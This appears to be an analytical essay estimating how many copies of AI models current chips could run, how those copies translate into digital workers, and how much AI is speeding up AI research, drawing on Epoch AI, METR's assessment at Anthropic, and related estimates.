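Suppose a million chips each run at 30% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about that of an H100 at 16 bits. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 100 billion FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, each copy uses 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so the chips could run 60 million copies, or 60 per chip.

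### How memory lowers the count

At 50 tokens per second, a pass can take only 20 milliseconds, in which an H100 can read at most 67 gigabytes. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters in total, stored at 4 bits and spread over 64 chips. Each chip then has to read about 8 gigabytes of weights per pass, which leaves 59 for the copies' KV caches. With 100,000 tokens of context per copy, the count depends heavily on the cache design:

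| Cache design | Cache per copy | Copies per chip | Copies on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Llama 3 70B | 33 GB | 1.8 | 1.8 million |
| As in DeepSeek-R1 | 7 GB | 8 | 8 million |
| As in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.09 GB | 60 | 60 million |

Arithmetic is still the limit only in the last row. The illustration also leaves out prefill and the arithmetic for attention, both of which grow with context.

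Sevilla includes both in a model that he calibrated against 111 test runs. He estimates how many output tokens per second the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second, enough for 400 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, that falls to 500 million tokens per second, enough for 10 million copies. The simple formula, at the chips' 4-bit speed and 30% use, would give about 4 billion tokens per second.

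Much of this gap comes from prefill, because Sevilla treats every request as new. An agent that keeps its cache between steps would avoid most of that prefill, so 10 million is probably too low for long-running agents.

### From copies to workers

A single company's compute is a more realistic starting point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year to serve customers. These estimates convert other chips to H100s by their 8-bit arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

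Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and that chips reach 5 to 30% of their rated speed. With these ranges, half of OpenAI's chips could run 3 million to 100 million copies of GPT-5, each at 50 tokens per second. Those chips are serving customers, so OpenAI would have to turn customers away to use them all for research.

A copy isn't the same as a worker. Epoch AI tried two ways of converting tokens into workdays, starting from an estimate that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day:

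- People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people.
- In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, it did the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the model can already do. One copy of the model writing 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, the work of 18 people by the first measure and of 0.5 to 5 by the second.

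### Does a tenfold saving mean ten times the staff?

By the formula, a tenfold cut in compute per token allows ten times as many copies. In an earlier post about their work on prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues write that inference efficiency determines "how many 'virtual workers' can operate in parallel". Epoch AI suggests that concentrating such workers on AI research "could substantially accelerate AI progress, further increasing the number of digital AI researchers". By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI labs have about 10,000 employees in total, so 1% of its 7 million digital workers would outnumber them seven to one.

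But some savings don't add copies. If a model needs fewer tokens per task, each copy finishes its work sooner, but the number of copies stays the same. A lower price per chip-second adds copies only if the company buys more chips, and a cut in profit margins adds none. Gundlach and colleagues' later estimate that algorithmic progress cuts costs about threefold a year is therefore a better guide to the number of copies than the 13-fold annual fall in prices.

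New chips add to that. Sevilla estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, the number of workers of fixed capability would grow about tenfold a year. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues argued that an AI workforce couldn't expand "overwhelmingly fast" while hardware and investment are limited. They were comparing their own estimates with claims that prices fall 1,000-fold a year, but tenfold annual growth would still be unlike that of any human workforce.

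### More copies or faster copies

Ten researchers working in parallel achieve less than one researcher working ten times as fast, because they duplicate work, spend time coordinating, and can't start on a step that depends on someone else's unfinished result. Cotra (2026) stresses this difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent speed-up however many people it hired. If each doubling of the number of copies of an automated researcher raised output by only 50%, ten times as many copies would produce less than four times as much.

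A developer can use part of the saving to run copies faster instead of running more of them, although faster tokens cost more to serve. At 50 tokens per second, a copy already runs at about six times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. Epoch AI also points out that copies could share what they learn, which should reduce duplicated work.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI research that takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

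**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same compute speeds up progress only 3.5-fold. The exponents are assumptions, but companies' spending provides a rough check. Epoch AI compiled these figures from press reports on Anthropic and from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff |
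|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | at most $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million |

Under a formula of this kind, a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. The two Chinese companies spent 72 to 75% of their combined staff and R&D compute budgets on compute. If the exponents matched those shares, ten times as much labour would less than double the rate of progress. This check is crude because R&D compute includes final training runs as well as experiments, and the staff figures include people who don't do research.

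Labs have continued to put most of their compute into R&D. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

One reply to the objection is that cheaper inference frees chips for experiments. How much this helps depends on how many chips the automated researchers use now. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Even if all of that 12% went to running models, and running them then needed no compute, the compute available for other R&D would grow only 1.14-fold.

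Cheaper inference lowers the cost of many experiments as well as the cost of automated researchers, because those experiments consist largely of running models. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and synthetic training data is text that a model has written. Gundlach and colleagues note that both depend mostly on output tokens. Cheaper inference reduces the cost of pretraining experiments much less.

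The 12% also allows a rough estimate of how many copies may already be at work. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used 60% of them for R&D, in line with its spending that year, 12% of that share would be about 86,000 chips. Its stock of chips has grown since then, so Anthropic could have had more than 86,000 copies doing research even at one copy per chip. However, some of the 12% may have gone to experiments that AI agents ran rather than to running the agents themselves.

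### Would labs choose more copies?

A lab can also spend the savings on a larger model or longer reasoning. Labs have so far done a lot of both, which is why the top-scoring models have become more expensive to run. Customers compete for the same chips, and Sevilla's rough indicators suggest their demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year.

This makes headcount a poor forecast of what labs will do, but it doesn't make the savings less valuable for research. A lab that prefers one strong researcher to ten weaker ones presumably expects more from the strong one. It could still run ten copies, so the savings should be worth at least as much to it as the extra copies would be.

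A cheap model that can't do the work at all is a more serious problem. Epoch AI notes that current models fail at many tasks people can do, however much inference compute the models use. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do 10% of the work in a research project at their usual speed, the project would finish at most ten times faster, no matter how many copies of the model the lab ran.

Falling costs partly answer this objection, because a capability that only the most expensive model has today usually becomes cheap within a year or two. Cheaper inference would therefore add few useful researchers until some model can do the critical work, but soon after that it would add a great many.

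### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

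The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

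METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". The copies at Anthropic are therefore still mostly making human researchers more productive, rather than replacing them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

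Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much extra research labour it would take to double the rate of progress. Because progress also comes from growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but self-reports can easily be too high.

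Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If labour and experiment compute rose by the same factor, then in Greenblatt's model labour would account for 55% of the resulting progress, reducing AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

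Tadepalli infers this increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on how it used its chips. Anthropic did have more chips to allocate, since Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If experiment compute did rise in step with labour, Cotra's first estimate of the increase in labour needed would fall from 4–9x to 2–3x.
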